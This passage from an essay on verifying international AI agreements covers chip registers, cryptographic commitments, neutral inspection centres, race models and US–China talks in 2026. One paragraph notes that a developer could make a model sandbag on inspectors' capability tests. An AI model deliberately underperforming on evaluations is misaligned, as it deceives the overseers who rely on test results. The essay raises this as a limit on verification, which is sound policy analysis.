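Neither mistake led to war. The United States could have retaliated with nuclear weapons whatever the Soviet Union had in its laboratories, so the error left the main deterrent intact. An AI project of the same size, hidden in violation of a treaty, would be more dangerous if it could make retaliation fail.

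### The dead zone

AI is even harder than biology to divide into peaceful and military parts. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how the prospects for arms control depend on how easily outsiders can tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones, and on how far the technology has spread through the economy and the armed forces. Arms control is most difficult in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where the uses look alike and the technology is everywhere.

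Vaynman and Volpe place AI there in their chapter in Kreps and colleagues. Nuclear inspectors can visit a power station without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft. To find out what an AI model is for, inspectors might need its code, training data and details of how its owners use it. That access could expose both military plans and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that attempts to control AI itself will fail, and that governments should instead make military AI easier to recognise.

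Governments have done something like this by accident. In the 1960s, space rockets and missiles stood on similar launch sites. The United States and the Soviet Union later moved their missiles into hardened underground silos but kept space rockets above ground, because above-ground rockets could lift more. Anyone with a satellite could then tell the two apart.

For AI, Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies. Members would agree to put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on separate hardware and networks, and make the systems' decisions easier to explain. They would audit one another and withhold military AI from countries that refused to follow the rules. Companies might join to keep their government customers. American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600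 million a year.

Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the cartel would depend on strong conditions. A secret lead must be short, cheating must bring only a limited advantage, and the rules must not reveal damaging commercial information. They also expect the major powers to reach milestones at about the same time, and breakthroughs to stay fairly public. The powerful unreleased models of 2026 make the last expectation doubtful. If a government believed that a secret lead of a few months could bring a decisive strategic advantage, the cartel would break down when states most needed it.

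Watermarks would also identify only the systems that a state had admitted were military. A general model that could plan a cyberattack or improve its successor would not have to carry one. The proposal might reduce mistakes about drones and missiles, but a government would learn little from it about its rival's best model.

### What inspectors could check

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that to verify an agreement on AI development, governments would need to know where the chips are, what they are being used for and what the resulting models can do. Chips are the easiest place to start because they are physical objects made in a small number of factories. Governments could register each one when it leaves the factory and check later that it is where its owner says. A register would miss chips that smugglers had already moved. Exempting gaming chips would also leave a gap, because some are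 nearly as capable as specialised ones.

Even without an agreement, satellite pictures and data on electricity use can expose a large site that a state has not declared. Inspectors could look inside declared sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes jointly monitored gates, which would stop owners from moving chips in or out unseen, and cameras to show whether anyone had altered the machines. It estimates the gates would be feasible in less than two years. Inspectors could visit data centres now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but visits are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

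Seeing a chip does not reveal what it is computing. The most detailed study of this problem comes from Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, who describe a way to check computations without handing over the secrets inside them:

1. As a developer trains a model, its chips or devices on its network produce "commitments". A commitment is a short string of characters that fixes what the data were without revealing them.
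2. The developer later sends the encrypted model, code and training data to a neutral data centre that both states have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the material matches the earlier commitments.
4. They run tests, including secret ones written by the other state, and release only the results.

Some leading chips already have security features that could produce the commitments. New features would take several years to design and spread, and nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues think network devices could be ready sooner, perhaps after several months of focused work, because these devices can use older, simpler chips that both states could make or examine together. The cost and difficulty of installing the devices everywhere are still uncertain.

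People are another source of evidence. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Harack and colleagues propose six layers of checks, three of which rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence services. Interviewers might notice when two engineers give inconsistent accounts of the same project. Better lie detectors might help too, though governments could abuse them. Harack and colleagues think states could set up these three layers fairly quickly but should not rely on them alone.

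| Method | Wrong estimate of present strength | Capability jump | Hidden progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Reduces errors about hardware | Shows growth in hardware only | Can expose large missing stocks |
| Satellites and electricity use | Reduces errors about hardware | Gives early warning of big new sites | Finds large sites but not their purpose |
| Data-centre inspection | Shows which chips a site has | Gives little warning | Exposes false declarations at known sites |
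| Chip and network records | Shows how much computing each model took | Reveals very large training runs but not better algorithms | Exposes secret training at known sites |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Adds detail of uneven quality | May reveal a new algorithm early | May expose a project that machines miss |
| Tests of unreleased models | Reduces errors about models | Reveals a jump after it has happened | Works only on models that inspectors know about |

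Combining detection methods could help more than perfecting one. In the earlier game about secret programmes, the risk of war disappeared once the leader had at least a 67 per cent chance of detecting a programme. Three independent methods, each with a 40 per cent chance of detection, would together have a 78 per cent chance. But if each also had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 14 per cent. Governments would need a way to investigate an alarm before acting on it.

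Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules for data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Verification would remain limited for AI weapons even then. They are much more hopeful than Vaynman and Volpe because their scheme would release test results instead of code and data, so inspections would reveal less. Harack (2026) makes the same case for new tools in *AI Verification*. The tools would shrink the dead zone if they work, but no two rival states have yet trusted their most valuable secrets to such a system.

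### Algorithms and unreleased models

Harack and colleagues deliberately based their verification scheme on pessimistic assumptions. They assume that developers can train models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve rapidly, and that armies and spies use AI for secret work that a treaty might have to cover. The scheme could still show whether a state was obeying a rule about computing, but it would be less useful for judging how strong the state was.

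Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and a laboratory then finds an algorithm ten times as efficient. The laboratory could use 10²⁵ operations to train a model that would previously have needed 10²⁶. Its rivals would face a capability jump even though it had obeyed the treaty and all its records were accurate. Governments could lower the limit to 10²⁵, but they would have to know that the algorithm existed and then monitor many smaller sites.

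A limit on what models can do would address the danger more directly, but it is harder to check. Nuclear inspectors can often use a physical measurement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. AI has no equivalent measurement, and research into how models work internally is not advanced enough to settle a dispute between experts.

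Inspectors would have to rely on tests, and a developer could make its model perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A commitment could prove that inspectors had received the model the developer trained, but not that the tests had found everything the model could do. Inspectors also cannot test a model they do not know exists. Network records might reveal an undeclared, unreleased model trained at a declared site, but inspectors would need a spy or a whistleblower to learn of one trained on a hidden collection of chips.

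Partial verification can even encourage cheating, as it did in the same game. Excellent inspections of data centres could make a government too confident that its rival has no secret algorithm.

### One-way and reciprocal inspection

A dominant state can demand inspections that it would not accept itself. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq had to admit weapons inspectors without any right to inspect the United States in return. Coe and Vaynman think this arrangement failed because Iraq could not safely be open. The United States was trying to organise Saddam's overthrow, and inspectors could learn things that would help it do so. Iraq blocked the most intrusive inspections even after it had suspended its weapons programmes.

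American intelligence agencies then had to guess. Iraq had been skilled at concealment in the past, so the lack of evidence seemed unsurprising, and in 2002 the agencies concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that the programmes continued. A hegemon that inspects a weak state's data centres could meet the same resistance and make the same mistake. One-way inspection also doesn't correct the weaker state's errors about the hegemon or make the hegemon's pledges of restraint believable.

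Two states that deter each other need reciprocal access, which is politically harder to arrange but gives each something to lose if it misuses what it learns. They may also need less of it. Coe and Vaynman observe that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few extra weapons would change the balance less. Secure retaliation could similarly reduce the monitoring an AI agreement needs by making cheating less rewarding. In the example with a 30 per cent chance of arming successfully, reducing the gain from cheating from 3 to 2 would lower the necessary chance of detection from 71 to 29 per cent.

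Hegemony tends to make verification harder. A weak state has much to gain by escaping domination, so the hegemon wants to monitor it closely. But the weak state has more to fear from inspectors, because the hegemon can attack it at little risk to itself. Mutual deterrence also depends on some secrets. No government would allow an inspection that helped its rival find its submarines, even to prove that its AI was harmless.

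New START, the treaty that capped the deployed strategic warheads of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries with no agreed limit on their arsenals. Decades of experience inspecting each other's arsenals did not prevent this, so a technically sound verification scheme for AI could also lapse when relations deteriorate.

### When knowledge makes a race worse

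Even accurate information may be harmful if it persuades a developer to take fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, μ (mu), and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

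A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, the outcome is worth 1 − e, where e measures enmity. A team with an enmity of 1 thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. Solving the model for two teams gives these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's capability, including their own | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
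|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, maximum capability 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that the danger rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. The table supports this conclusion when more knowledge is compared with complete ignorance. But a government already knows something about its own AI, so verification would mostly move the government from the middle column to the last. That doesn't change the danger in the top row, but raises it in the second and lowers it in the third.

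The size of the lead explains much of the difference. When both teams' capabilities are public, the leading team can choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to 1. With an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 90 per cent for a lead of 0.1 and 40 per cent for a lead of 0.6. Learning that the race is close is therefore dangerous, and states in a balance-of-power order are more likely to learn this than a hegemon with a wide lead.

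Emery-Xu, Park and Trager returned to the question in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They also model competitors who trade safety for a better chance of winning, and compare races in which rivals know more or less about one another. In their analysis, revealing capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on the circumstances.

Both models leave out nuclear retaliation and preventive war, so the risk of fighting could fall even as their measure of danger rises. They also concern information about capability, whereas inspectors could check safety precautions, and a neutral data centre could confirm that an AI model had passed agreed tests without publishing its score. A developer that knew its rival was taking the same precautions would have less reason to abandon its own. This kind of transparency is narrower than the clear view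 of rivals' progress that Kreps wants, but it might avoid some of the pressure to race.

### Diplomacy in 2026

In late September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The American text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese text calls them an AI dialogue. President Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and had proposed replacing it with "super intelligence", so the American name does not mean that the talks are only about AI far beyond human ability.

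The two governments planned their next exchange for November. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). These measures could help a government ask about an alarming event before reacting. They gave neither country the right to inspect the other's laboratories or data centres.

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

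The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such an agreement would be very hard to verify. Harack and colleagues rate rules for AI weapons as the least verifiable of the agreements they examined, and an outsider could not easily tell whether an officer had considered each recommendation carefully or simply approved them all.

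A military scare shows how little human involvement may guarantee. In September, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) described an incident from that spring, during the war with Iran. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a large language model to help prepare an intelligence report, which wrongly identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces made plans to intercept and board the ship, but officials found the mistake shortly before the operation.

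The account rests on four anonymous sources (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). Biddle treats the incident as a near-war in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026). Boarding the ship might well have caused a serious crisis, but nobody knows whether China would have fought over it. The mistake was about the ship's cargo, not China's AI.

A promise to keep humans involved would not have prevented the error, because an analyst used the model, commanders acted on the report, and officials eventually caught it. A call to Beijing might have helped, but Washington would have had to reveal its suspicion and could not have been sure of an honest answer. The new channel is for AI incidents, but the Americans thought they were dealing with a nuclear shipment until someone checked the report.
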